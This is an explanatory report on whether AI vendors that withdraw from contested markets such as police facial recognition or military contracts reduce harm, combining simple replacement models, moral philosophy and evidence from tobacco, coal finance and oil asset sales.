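# When a cautious AI vendor leaves a risky market: does harm fall, or do other sellers take its place?

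## What counts as withdrawal and how its effect is reckoned

Withdrawal is a vendor's decision to stop, pause or refuse the supply of a capability to some or all buyers. In artificial intelligence, the contested capabilities have included facial recognition for police, language models for the military, and models that can find and exploit software flaws. Vendors that withdraw usually say they fear the harm their product could do. People disagree about whether withdrawal reduces that harm, since the buyer may still want the capability and someone else may be willing to sell it.

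At a Washington Post online event on June 11, 2020, days after IBM and Amazon had announced limits on their own sales of facial recognition, Microsoft president Brad Smith warned against a future in which all the responsible companies "cede this market to those who are not prepared to take a stance" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) quotes the last words as "make a stand" and adds his call for Congress to act, "not just tech companies alone."

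At the same event, Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed it, although his remark on its own sounds like a case for staying in the market. He had made the argument at more length eighteen months earlier, in a speech transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018). He said that Microsoft had already turned down deals that it thought would put people's rights at risk, but that an unregulated market makes companies choose between responsibility and market share, and that less thoughtful sellers could "cause the market to tip." He proposed a regulatory floor, which is one form of a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once. Unilateral restraint, by contrast, means that one developer slows, withholds or stops while its rivals remain free to continue.

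Campaigners against police facial recognition saw more value in a refusal to sell. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, commended IBM for leaving and encouraged other companies to follow, according to Consumer Reports' *IBM Exits Facial Recognition Business, Citing Concerns Over Racial Bias*. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who studies the technology, told the magazine that IBM might be sacrificing little money but that its exit had a clear benefit, "increasing the pressure on others to do better right away." The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the announcements a "momentary reprieve" during which police could not buy from two major companies, and urged lawmakers to use that time to ban government use altogether. Smith and the campaigners both wanted legislation, though of very different kinds, and they disagreed about what withdrawal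 does in the meantime.

### Four kinds of withdrawal

Leaving a product line is the broadest act, because the vendor stops supplying everyone, including customers with harmless or useful applications. IBM did this in June 2020, when its chief executive wrote to members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (quoted in Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020).

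A vendor can also pause sales to one class of buyer. Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* barred police from using its facial recognition software for a year but let organizations that look for trafficking victims and missing children keep using it. The product stays on the market and the vendor can resume sales quickly, so a patient buyer may wait. Microsoft's pledge was also a pause, but its end depended on a law rather than a date.

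A vendor can refuse a buyer's contract terms and still want to keep the buyer. In early 2026, the US Department of War insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive refused to give up two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, strongly preferred to keep serving the department. The department had threatened to remove the company from its systems if it held out. A vendor that refuses two uses can therefore lose all its work for the buyer to a rival, including work it never objected to. Amodei also promised to help with a smooth transition to another provider, which protects military operations from disruption and makes replacement faster.

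Withholding a new capability takes nothing away from most buyers, because they have never had it. The vendor is typically a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* instead offered it to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, to give defenders a head start in finding flaws. The withholding was in effect a delay, since less than three months later the company released a public version that hands certain cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Other sellers also cannot replace a withheld capability until one of them builds it, whereas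 a buyer who loses an existing product can call another seller the same week.

### The direct change in harm

The baseline for all four acts is what would have happened had the vendor stayed. Let H be the harm that the withdrawn use would have done in that case over a fixed period. The change in direct harm can then be calculated in three steps.

1. The vendor withdraws, and the harm H from its own supply disappears.
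2. Other suppliers take up some of the withdrawn use. The replacement rate, r, is the share they take up, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
3. The replacement use may be more or less harmful than what it replaces. The harm ratio, k, is the harm done by one unit of the replacement use divided by the harm done by one unit of the withdrawn use. The replacement use as a whole does harm of rkH.

The change is what appears minus what disappears:

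rkH − H = H(rk − 1)

Direct harm falls only if rk is below 1. Suppose H = 100 and k = 1.5, so each unit of replacement use does 50 percent more harm than the use it replaces. If other sellers take up 80 percent of the withdrawn use, rk is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and harm rises by 20. If they take up half, rk is 0.75 and harm falls by 25. The break-even replacement rate is 1/k, which is two thirds here.

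Smith's warning holds only if r and k are both high. If the remaining sellers are as careful as the one that left, k is 1, and even complete replacement only brings harm back to its old level. If their supply is twice as harmful, withdrawal still reduces harm if less than half of the use moves to them. Evidence that some buyers found another seller is therefore not enough to show that harm rose. A drop in total use does not prove that harm fell either, because the remaining use may be harmful enough to outweigh the drop.

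The value of k depends on which buyers move as well as on the new seller. For example, ten buyers might use the product equally, with two doing 40 units of harm each and the other eight 2.5 each, for a total of 100. When the vendor leaves, the eight give up and the two switch to a seller with exactly the same safeguards. The replacement rate r is only 0.2, but each replaced unit of use does 40 units of harm, compared with an average of 10 before, so k is 4. Harm falls by 20, not by the 80 that the replacement rate alone would suggest. Multiplying an r from one group of buyers by a k from another is therefore unreliable.

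The sum also assumes that the withdrawn use did net harm, which some vendors dispute. Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, told an interviewer in September 2019 that in two and a half years the company had received no reports of police misusing its facial recognition. Keeping such tools from the police was "the wrong optimization," he said in Frontline's *Andy Jassy*. If he was right, H is negative, and withdrawing makes things worse if no other seller steps in. But the absence of complaints is weak evidence that he was right, because people have no reason to complain until they learn that the tool was used on them. *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement* (Boghani, 2020) describes a Florida man facing drug charges who learned that facial recognition had identified him when he deposed the detectives in his case, and not before.

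### Delay and small vendors

Replacement is rarely instant. Buyers have to find a seller, sign a contract and train staff, and a rival may first have to build the thing. Suppose that the withdrawn use would have done harm at a steady rate over a period T, and that replacement starts only after a delay D. The replacement harm then accrues for only part of the period, and the change becomes

H[rk(1 − D/T) − 1]

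In the first example, where H = 100 over one year, k = 1.5 and r = 0.8, immediate replacement raised harm by 20. With a delay of three months, rk(1 − D/T) is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, and harm over the year falls by 10. The break-even delay, at which withdrawal leaves harm unchanged, is two months.

The measured effect of a withdrawal depends heavily on the period chosen. In this example, a three-month delay prevents a fixed 30 units of harm, while the more harmful replacement adds 20 units a year for as long as it lasts. The added harm cancels the saving after eighteen months, and over two years the withdrawal raises total harm by 10 units.

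A delay is worth more if somebody uses the time to change what comes after it; otherwise the vendor has only postponed the outcome. EFF wanted legislatures to pass bans during the delay, and Amazon hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to write rules. Anthropic gave defenders time to repair software before models of the same strength became common, which would lower the harm a later replacement could do. In the formula, a ban lowers r and a repaired flaw lowers k.

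A vendor that sold almost nothing removes almost nothing by leaving, whatever r and k are, because both multiply H, which is close to zero. The Los Angeles Times reported that Microsoft was not supplying facial recognition to any US police department when it promised not to. IBM had no publicly known facial recognition contracts in the United States, according to VentureBeat's *IBM walked away from facial recognition. What about Amazon and Microsoft?*. H also includes sales that the vendor would have made later, and Microsoft had been receiving requests, including one it turned down from a California law enforcement agency that wanted the software for body and car cameras. So zero is probably too low for Microsoft. Still, if announcements like these did much good, most of it must have come from something other than the lost sales.

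### Indirect effects

The indirect effects of a withdrawal are those that do not come through the lost sales. Rivals may withdraw too, or legislators may take the withdrawal as a cue to act. The vendor may lose its influence over how the buyer uses the technology, and a rival may use the revenue it gains to grow faster. The full change in harm is H(rk − 1) + I, where I is the net harm these effects add (negative if they reduce it). For a vendor with few sales, I accounts for nearly all of the change.

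Smith and the campaigners disagree most directly about imitation. Buolamwini counted it as a benefit if other companies followed IBM, but Smith feared that all the responsible companies would leave. Each may have been right about a different part of the calculation. Every further exit leaves buyers with fewer sellers, which should lower r. But if the careful sellers leave first, those who remain are less careful on average, and k rises.

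How far r falls depends partly on market concentration, the extent to which a few sellers dominate a market. If three of four suppliers leave, a buyer may struggle to find another. Facial recognition had many suppliers. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, analysed algorithms from almost 100 companies, though some may not have sold to police. Replacement is even easier with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because its developer can stop distributing it but cannot recall existing copies.

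### What can be observed

Once a vendor leaves a market, nobody can observe what would have happened had it stayed. Comparing use before and after the withdrawal can mislead, because vendors tend to withdraw when a technology is already facing opposition. In the week of the 2020 announcements, there were mass protests over police violence, and Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to restrict facial recognition on body camera footage. If police use had dropped that summer, it would have been hard to tell how much of the drop the withdrawals caused.

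The records of use are also poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) found that fourteen used the technology in criminal investigations and that all fourteen used systems belonging to non-federal bodies. Only one of the fourteen knew which of those systems its employees were using. As of March 2026, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had only partly acted on GAO's recommendation to track which non-federal systems employees use. An agency that doesn't know which systems its employees use cannot report what they switched to when a vendor left. Borrowing makes switching even harder to trace, because an officer who loses one product can run the search on another agency's system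 without any new purchase.

Vendors do not necessarily know more, and without a count of users, H can only be guessed. Jassy said in the Frontline interview that he did not think Amazon knew how many police departments used facial recognition, although it knew of some. EFF at first listed Microsoft among the largest sellers of face surveillance to police and then had to publish a correction.

Estimating r, k and the indirect effects requires different kinds of evidence. The best evidence for r is a record of what the same buyers did before and after they lost access, ideally compared with similar buyers who kept it. AI vendors seldom publish such records, so withdrawals in industries with better sales data are useful, though software is easier to copy than most goods. For a withheld capability, the closest measure is the time rivals take to match it, which gives D in the formula for delay.

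Evidence on k has to compare the harm done with one seller's product to the harm done with another's. For facial recognition, the NIST analysis comes closest to this comparison. It found that systems misidentified people of Asian or African descent 10 to 100 times more often than white people. But Amazon had submitted no algorithm, so the results could not show whether a police department that left Amazon would end up with a worse product. Errors are also only one kind of harm. Consumer Reports noted an earlier audit that found IBM's software failed on almost 35 percent of darker-skinned women. By that measure, k would be below 1 for a buyer who moved from IBM to a more accurate product. Someone concerned mainly about surveillance could put k above 1 for the same move, because a system that recognizes more faces can track more people. People who count different harms can therefore look at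 the same test and disagree about whether k is above or below 1.

The evidence for indirect effects is mostly the order of events and the reasons people gave, supplemented by theoretical models of how rivals respond. Amazon announced its pause two days after IBM's letter and hours after VentureBeat published Buolamwini's appeal to other companies to follow IBM. This sequence fits the campaigners' account, but according to EFF, Amazon cited the protests, which would have put pressure on the company whether or not IBM had left.

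## What economic and ethical theory predicts when one seller leaves

Textbook supply and demand gives a rough estimate of the replacement rate, r, before anyone has traced a single buyer. Assume that many sellers offer the same product at one price, and that one of them withdraws W units. Buyers now want more than the remaining sellers offer, so the price rises. For each unit rise in price, rivals supply S more units and buyers demand D fewer. (D stood for delay earlier, but here it measures the response of demand.) The price stops rising once the two responses together have closed the gap. If P is the total rise,

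W = SP + DP, so P = W/(S + D)

Rivals have added SP units, and dividing that by W gives

r = S/(S + D)

If S = 4 and D = 1 and the vendor withdraws 100 units, the price rises by 20, rivals supply 80 more units, and buyers purchase 20 fewer. Rivals therefore replace 80 percent of the withdrawn amount. In a market of 1,000 units, total use falls by 2 percent, which would be hard to see in sales figures.

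Direct harm changes by H(rk − 1), so in this example it falls only if the harm ratio k is below 1.25. In general, k must be below 1 + D/S. If rivals respond to price much more strongly than buyers do, even a slightly more harmful replacement raises total harm.

Careers advisers have applied the same model to workers. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* examines how many more jobs of a given type are created when one more person joins the labour pool for it. In the notation above, the answer is D/(S + D) of a job, because the newcomer partly displaces others. Kuhn objects in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms hire every qualified person they can find rather than filling a quota, so a new recruit displaces nobody. Some software buyers may behave the same way. If an agency already buys every tool that passes its tests, it has no other tool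 to buy when one vendor leaves, although its staff may use the remaining ones more.

### Why software is easy to replace, and what gets in the way

A rival that has already built a piece of software can supply another copy at almost no cost. It can therefore serve the departing seller's customers with hardly any rise in price, so S is much larger than D. If S is 99 and D is 1, for example, r is 99 percent.

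The derivation assumes that all products are identical. When they differ, a buyer compares its second choice with going without. Suppose a rival's product is worth $70,000 a year to a police department and costs $60,000 a year, and switching would require a one-time expense of $15,000 to move data and retrain staff. The department would gain $10,000 a year and recoup the switching cost after eighteen months, but it might not switch if it plans one budget at a time. If the rival's product were worse, and worth only $55,000 a year, no department would switch at that price, however far ahead it planned.

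A vendor that controls a platform can make switching even harder. If it runs the cloud service that holds the buyer's records, a rival's product may not work with those records. Slow procurement mostly delays replacement, though a long tender also gives opponents time to stop the purchase. A rival that expects lawsuits will ask for a higher price or stay out, and a buyer that expects them may abandon that use of AI altogether.

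Large AI models also need computing power for every answer. A rival whose chips are all busy cannot serve a new customer without turning an old one away, so its total supply barely responds to price until it gets more chips. When one seller leaves, total use therefore falls, but the contested use may not. If an intelligence agency outbids a film studio for the same chips, the studio goes without and the agency carries on as before. S can therefore predict harm only if it measures how much of the contested use rivals will supply, including with capacity they take from harmless customers.

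### Market concentration

The formula works best for a small vendor, because it treats S as constant. When a dominant seller leaves, the others may run out of staff or chips long before they can replace what it supplied. A larger share of use then disappears, at least for a while.

But a larger gap is also more profitable for an entrant to fill. Suppose building a competing product costs $50 million and each customer brings in $100,000 of profit a year. If a vendor with 50 customers leaves, an entrant that wins all of them needs ten years to recover its costs. If the vendor had 1,000 customers, the entrant needs six months. So r may be low just after a dominant seller leaves and high two years later.

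The newcomers could sell more than the old vendor did. Suppose a monopolist faces demand of 100 − P, where P is now the price itself, and has no cost per copy. It earns the most by charging 50 and selling 50 copies. If two firms replace it and each chooses its best output given the other's, they sell about 67 copies in total at a price of about 33. The extra 17 copies count as an indirect effect, since r cannot exceed 1. Sales can rise this way only if the monopolist had been keeping the other firms out, perhaps by threatening to undercut them.

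### "If I don't, someone else will"

People also excuse taking part in a harmful trade by predicting that a rival would step in if they left. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons research. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he does not. Glover noted that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. If the excuse is valid, it seems to cover contract killers too, since someone will always take the job. Yet Glover thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find the excuse very hard to refute.

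Glover thought that asking "what if everyone did the same?" fails as a reply. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that a full description of the act must include the waiting replacement. On that description, if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, nothing would change. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description gives a different answer but can lead to disaster. A country might disarm because the world would be better if all countries did, and its armed neighbours might then destroy it.

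Another reply is that all the sellers share responsibility for the total harm, so none can count its own part as zero. Glover supported a version of this with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. One week, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The next week, each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers still go hungry, but each bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, because nobody can notice the loss of one bean. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

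The principle refutes the claim that a small contribution doesn't count. In the market above, a vendor that withdraws one unit cuts total use by a fifth of a unit, and that reduction matters even if nobody would notice it. But the bandits' thefts add up, whereas a replacement seller's supply takes the place of the first seller's. If r is 1, dividing the blame among all the willing sellers does not show whether one of them would reduce harm by leaving.

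For a single contract, r is the probability that another vendor supplies it, and a seller can appeal to the chance that its refusal will prevent the sale. Suppose nine other vendors could take the contract and each would independently refuse with a probability of 80 percent. The chance that all nine refuse is 0.8 to the ninth power, or about 13 percent, so it is false that the seller's refusal makes no difference. With only three other vendors, the chance would be 51 percent. Whether the chance is large enough to justify refusing depends on k, the harm the replacement would do relative to the seller. If the replacement is 50 percent more harmful, refusing reduces expected harm only if the chance of preventing the sale exceeds one third. With nine other vendors, refusing would therefore raise expected harm, by about 30 percent.

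But one vendor's refusal probably influences others. If one vendor's public exit raised every other vendor's probability of refusing from 80 to 90 percent, the chance that all nine refuse would rise from 13 to 39 percent. Expected harm would then fall by about 8 percent, even with the more harmful replacement. In this example, the case for leaving depends entirely on whether the exit changes what other sellers do.

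### What experiments show about norms

Several experiments have tested how people behave when they think others would replace them. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), participants could earn money by agreeing to the killing of mice. Some decided alone about one mouse, while others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if at least one member agreed. A significantly larger share agreed in the groups, where one person's refusal might not save any mice.

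Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), built laboratory markets in which each trade earned the traders money and cancelled donations for measles vaccines. One market limited each person to one unit and another to three, so a trader who abstained could reduce the total number of trades. In a third, any trader could serve the whole market alone, so no one could reduce the total by abstaining. In that third market, 83 percent of participants tried to make trades that brought them tiny gains and did comparatively large harm, against 16 percent in the single-unit market and 32 percent in the three-unit market.

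Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they still held the norm when they stopped following it. The least scrupulous traders were not the main cause either, because the result was the same when Ziegler and colleagues grouped only people with moral preferences close to the median. If vendors behave similarly, a firm that replaces the one that left need not be unusually careless. The experiment therefore supports the high r in Smith's warning but not the high k.

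Other researchers have found that norms hold up better. The experimental results in Bartling and Özdemir's *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023) were consistent with a clear social norm limiting the effect of the excuse. The 2017 working paper version made the stronger claim that participants did not use the excuse where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but that where there was no norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else might do so anyway.

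Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tried to explain this disagreement with a survey experiment on about 2,400 people in Germany. Respondents chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight or a train ride from Munich to Paris. Some also read that the plane would fly anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In preliminary results, such statements led to more selfish choices, especially for transport and clothing. They also raised respondents' estimates of how many others would choose selfishly.

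These participants were all individuals playing for modest sums, whereas a company has lawyers, shareholders and a reputation to consider. Still, the experiments suggest that public disapproval may do little while each seller expects the others to sell. Ziegler and colleagues found that traders became more active when led to believe that more of the others were active. A withdrawal that changed this expectation could lower r, but a vendor that leaves while predicting that its rivals will quickly take its place may encourage them to do so.

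### Integrity

In 1973, the British philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case in which refusing a job makes the outcome worse. In the abridged text *Against Utilitarianism* (Williams), George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he declines, the job will go to a man without his scruples who will probably push the research harder. In the report's terms, r is 1 and k is above 1, so direct harm rises if George refuses.

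Under utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, George should accept. Williams doubted that this was right, and certainly that it was obvious. He thought utilitarians leave out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what others do. He saw this idea as closely connected with integrity.

Glover was not persuaded. He called a related view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objected that a person who refuses to take part in a wrong may leave others to suffer the consequences. He also thought that people admire the character of someone who refuses, perhaps rightly, and then mistakenly conclude that refusing was the right act.

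The same confusion can easily arise with companies. An executive may have good moral reasons to refuse a contract, and the refusal may still leave the people affected by the technology worse off. Integrity is a reason to refuse whatever the values of r and k, so it cannot be evidence about either of them. Integrity in Williams's sense also belongs more clearly to the people who run a company or work there than to the company itself.

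Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who declines can do useful research instead, can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite, and may slightly change what his colleagues find respectable. Small changes can also reinforce themselves in what Glover called spirals, which he compared to a run on a currency, where each sale makes the next more likely. Williams thought that George was too obscure to set a precedent and that other people had probably already made up their minds. Glover agreed that an obscure scientist might have no influence, but thought someone like Bertrand Russell could have a great deal. A large company that announces its exit to Congress has influence closer to Russell's than to George's. Where side effects are too weak, Glover accepted the excuse, though he added that it might sometimes be better not to publish that conclusion.

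### Leaving or staying to exert influence

A vendor that objects to a buyer's plans can also stay and try to change them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how members or customers of a failing organization can leave (exit) or complain and press for change (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain. He pointed out that the people who care most about quality often leave first, which removes the most effective critics, and that complaints are more effective when the person complaining could leave.

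The second point is a problem for vendors who stay to have influence. A buyer that could replace the vendor within a week has little reason to accept its conditions, so the high replacement rate that makes leaving futile also weakens persuasion. Influence through the product's design, such as logging every search by default, is more robust, but it lasts only while the buyer doesn't mind enough to switch. Existing safeguards are already included in H, and losing them when the vendor leaves raises k, so only influence that the vendor would gain later by staying belongs among the indirect effects.

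Staying also has drawbacks. Glover imagined a scientist who takes a weapons job and works as slowly as he can without losing it. Glover doubted that a person could keep up the deception for years without damaging the rest of his life. A vendor that stayed to obstruct its customer would have a similar problem, and the customer would probably notice.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare the two strategies formally, for investors and consumers who want companies to pollute less. Each firm is either dirty, in which case it does harm h, or clean, which costs it c. Cleaning up benefits society if h is greater than c. Each person puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on other people's welfare. Voice takes the form of a binding shareholder vote. If n investors own equal shares of a firm, each loses only c/n when it becomes clean, and votes for this if

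λ[h − (1 − 1/n)c] − c/n > 0

As n grows, the personal loss approaches zero and the condition becomes h > c for anyone whose λ is above zero. The vote therefore gives the best result for society if most shareholders care about others even slightly, but it never makes a dirty firm clean if most do not care at all.

They illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million to incinerate a toxic substance. Instead, it released the substance into the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of harm. In their hypothetical calculation, incineration would cost an owner of 20 percent of the company $3.8 million, and an investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 only 19 cents. That investor would only have to care enough to give up 19 cents for a social gain of $331 million.

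Exit is weaker because of replacement. When some investors sell their shares in dirty firms, others who care only about returns buy them at a slightly lower price. If a fraction m of investors divest in a market of N firms, the number of firms that become clean is

mN − m(1 − m)c/b

where b is the slope of the demand curve for shares. With N = 100 and c/b = 50, divestment by 20 percent of investors makes 12 firms clean rather than 20. The smaller b is, the more easily other investors absorb the shares, just as a large S lets rivals absorb a vendor's customers. Investors must also care much more before they join. If every firm faced DuPont's choice, divestment could clean them all up only if every investor would give up 19 cents for a social gain of about $4.70. Exit can even lower welfare, because it may push some firms to clean up when this costs more than the harm it prevents.

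The result for voice depends on the strong assumptions that everyone knows h and c, that the vote binds the company, and that shareholders weigh the cost of cleaning up as well as the pollution. If they counted only the pollution, they would vote to cut too much of it. Broccardo and colleagues also note that one owner with a majority of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook, can block the others.

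A vendor can negotiate terms, design the product and argue, but it has no vote in a police department or a defence ministry, so the theorem gives little support to a vendor that stays in the hope of being heard. It applies better to shareholders who want to change the vendor itself. Broccardo and colleagues also discuss a single employer facing many workers, which is closer to a government contract. If enough workers refuse to work for the employer while it is dirty, it may clean up to get them back, and they then lose nothing by refusing. Similarly, a ministry that needs one of four capable vendors can ignore one refusal, but it may have to change its terms if all four refuse them.

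The model also leaves out public persuasion, which its authors call their biggest limitation. They assume that people's concern for others stays the same. In practice, an exit campaign makes news each time a well-known person or institution joins, while a shareholder vote makes news at most twice, when the company announces it and when the votes are counted. Exit can therefore put pressure even on people who do not care about the harm. A small, determined group can use that pressure for good or bad causes.

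## Measured effects of seller withdrawals in other industries

Researchers have found usable comparison groups for sellers' withdrawals from cigarettes, coal finance and oil fields. They have no good control group for a fourth example, execution drugs, but court records describe in detail what buyers did after suppliers refused to sell to them.

### Cigarettes at CVS

In September 2014, the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 US stores. Supermarkets, petrol stations and other pharmacies went on selling the same brands, so in theory the replacement rate r should be close to 1.

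Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, used a panel of households that scan and report everything they buy. They followed for a year 8,952 households that had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling tobacco. They counted a household as having stopped if it bought no cigarettes for six months. After adjustment for income, earlier purchases and other differences, households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely to stop than those that had bought them only elsewhere (95 percent confidence interval, 6 to 81 percent).

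A second comparison used the previous year as a baseline. While CVS still sold tobacco, 17 percent of its exclusive customers stopped buying cigarettes over the autumn and winter. A year later, after CVS had withdrawn, 27 percent did. Among all other cigarette buyers, the figure was 12 percent in both years. So of every 100 exclusive customers, about 83 would have kept buying if CVS had still sold tobacco, and 73 did. This gives an r of about 0.88, counted in households. The estimate is rough because the later group had only 94 exclusive customers.

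These customers were also unusual in that half of them had bought four packs or fewer in three months. Another 453 households in the main study had bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere, and they were no more likely to stop than people who never bought them at CVS. Judging by the average purchases in the study, these 453 households accounted for about three quarters of the packs that the panel bought at CVS. If they bought those packs in other shops instead, r for CVS's sales as a whole was about 0.97, though this leaves out anyone who cut down without stopping.

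With an r that high, total sales should hardly have changed, yet Polinski and colleagues also report a fall across whole states. They compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15 percent of the retail market with the three states in their data where it had no stores. Over eight months, smokers in the 13 states bought about five fewer packs each than the trend predicted, or 95 million packs in total, which they put at 1 percent of sales. That is a lot for one chain, given that all US pharmacies together sold only about 4.5 percent of the country's cigarettes in 2009, according to *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy* (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022).

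The 95 million figure is probably too high. It includes a decline that grew month by month but leaves out an immediate rise of 0.52 packs per smoker per month, which was not statistically significant. If that rise was real and lasted all eight months, it would cancel about four of the five packs per smoker and leave a total reduction of roughly 20 million packs. CVS also ran a large advertising campaign urging smokers to quit, so part of any fall may have come from the campaign rather than from the end of cigarette sales at CVS. CVS paid for the study, whose authors all worked for the company at the time.

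Later studies found smaller and less consistent effects. Phillips and colleagues used a Census Bureau survey of 13,814 smokers in metropolitan areas, some interviewed before CVS stopped selling tobacco and others after. Daily smokers, who made up 78 percent of the sample, showed no significant change. Where CVS ran a large share of the pharmacies, occasional smokers smoked about 29 percent fewer cigarettes on the days they smoked, relative to areas without CVS. That is about one cigarette fewer, from an average of four. Occasional smokers are more likely to buy on impulse, so removing the display behind the till may affect them more.

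*Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) found that attempts to quit rose by about 2 percent in counties with many CVS stores, but found no effect in rural areas and no shift from daily to occasional smoking. Pradeep Chintagunta and Ali Goli found little evidence that smokers' overall behaviour changed in several markets where pharmacies had stopped selling tobacco, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Should Drug Stores Be in the Tobacco Business?*. For regular smokers, then, other sellers almost entirely replaced the pharmacies.

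### Bank loans to coal companies

*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) found that coal companies did not replace lost lenders as easily as smokers replaced CVS. They might have been expected to, since one bank's money is as good as another's. The investor model of Broccardo and colleagues rests on a similar assumption.

Researchers collected the coal policies of 82 banks and scored each one by the share of a fixed list of possible coal deals that it ruled out. The Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14 because it refused little beyond new coal power plants and mountaintop-removal mines. Barclays scored 0.93. Most of the policies ruled out particular uses, often in stages over years, rather than requiring a complete exit.

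Green and Vallee then measured how exposed each of 486 coal companies was to the policies. A company's exposure is the average strength of its lenders' policies, weighted by the share of its financing each lender arranged between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. For example, a company that raised half its debt through a bank with a score of 0.8 and the rest through banks with no policy has an exposure of 0.4. Using earlier financing matters because companies could not have chosen those lenders with the later policies in mind.

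Among companies of similar size in the same country, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure cut the debt a company raised each year by about 20 percent. Green and Vallee found no sign that exposed companies turned to new banks without a coal policy or sold shares instead. Existing lenders without a policy may have taken a larger part of each loan, but the data on each lender's part are poor. The companies' total long-term debt also fell, so borrowing missing from the loan data probably did not make up the difference.

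After 2015, a power plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure to the policies was 41 percent more likely to retire in a given year. Exposure did not predict retirements before 2015, when the policies were not yet in force.

The working-paper version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions, but called this an upper bound because other power stations must replace some of the lost electricity. It suggested halving the figure, since coal plants emit nearly twice as much per unit of electricity as the average source. Even if all the lost electricity is replaced (r = 1), the harm ratio k is therefore only about a half. The published version estimates 0.62 gigaton.

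The study's main weakness is that it compares more exposed coal companies with less exposed ones. If the less exposed companies expanded because the others shrank, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the global effect. World coal production was still growing. The result also depends heavily on five banks, which account for 88 percent of the statistical weight. Green and Vallee checked whether coal clients of these or other banks had already been in decline, and found no trend that would explain the result.

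Other bank withdrawals have failed. In the same paper, Green and Vallee discuss Operation Choke Point, a US Department of Justice campaign that led some banks to drop clients in controversial industries. Those clients replaced all the credit they lost. Few banks had left, whereas banks with coal policies had previously supplied about 60 percent of the coal industry's debt finance. An earlier set of policies against mountaintop mining had no effect because the banks kept lending.

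The loss of bank financing also took time to affect coal companies. The finance chief of the Australian producer Whitehaven Coal said in 2020 that its banking relationships were strong. By 2023 he was saying it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding."

### Oil fields sold to less careful owners

When an oil company sells a field, the buyer gets everything it needs to take the seller's place. The wells keep pumping, so r is close to 1 from the first day, and the effect on harm depends almost entirely on k.

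*Transferred Emissions*, a 2022 study by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the Environmental Defense Fund, examined oil and gas deals around the world from 2017 to 2021. It found that 155 deals moved assets from companies with net-zero targets to companies without them, about twice as many as went the other way. The share of deals that weakened some climate commitment rose from 10 percent in 2018 to 15 percent in 2021. The study used the commitments companies held in early 2022, even for earlier deals, so some sellers counted as having net-zero targets had none when they sold.

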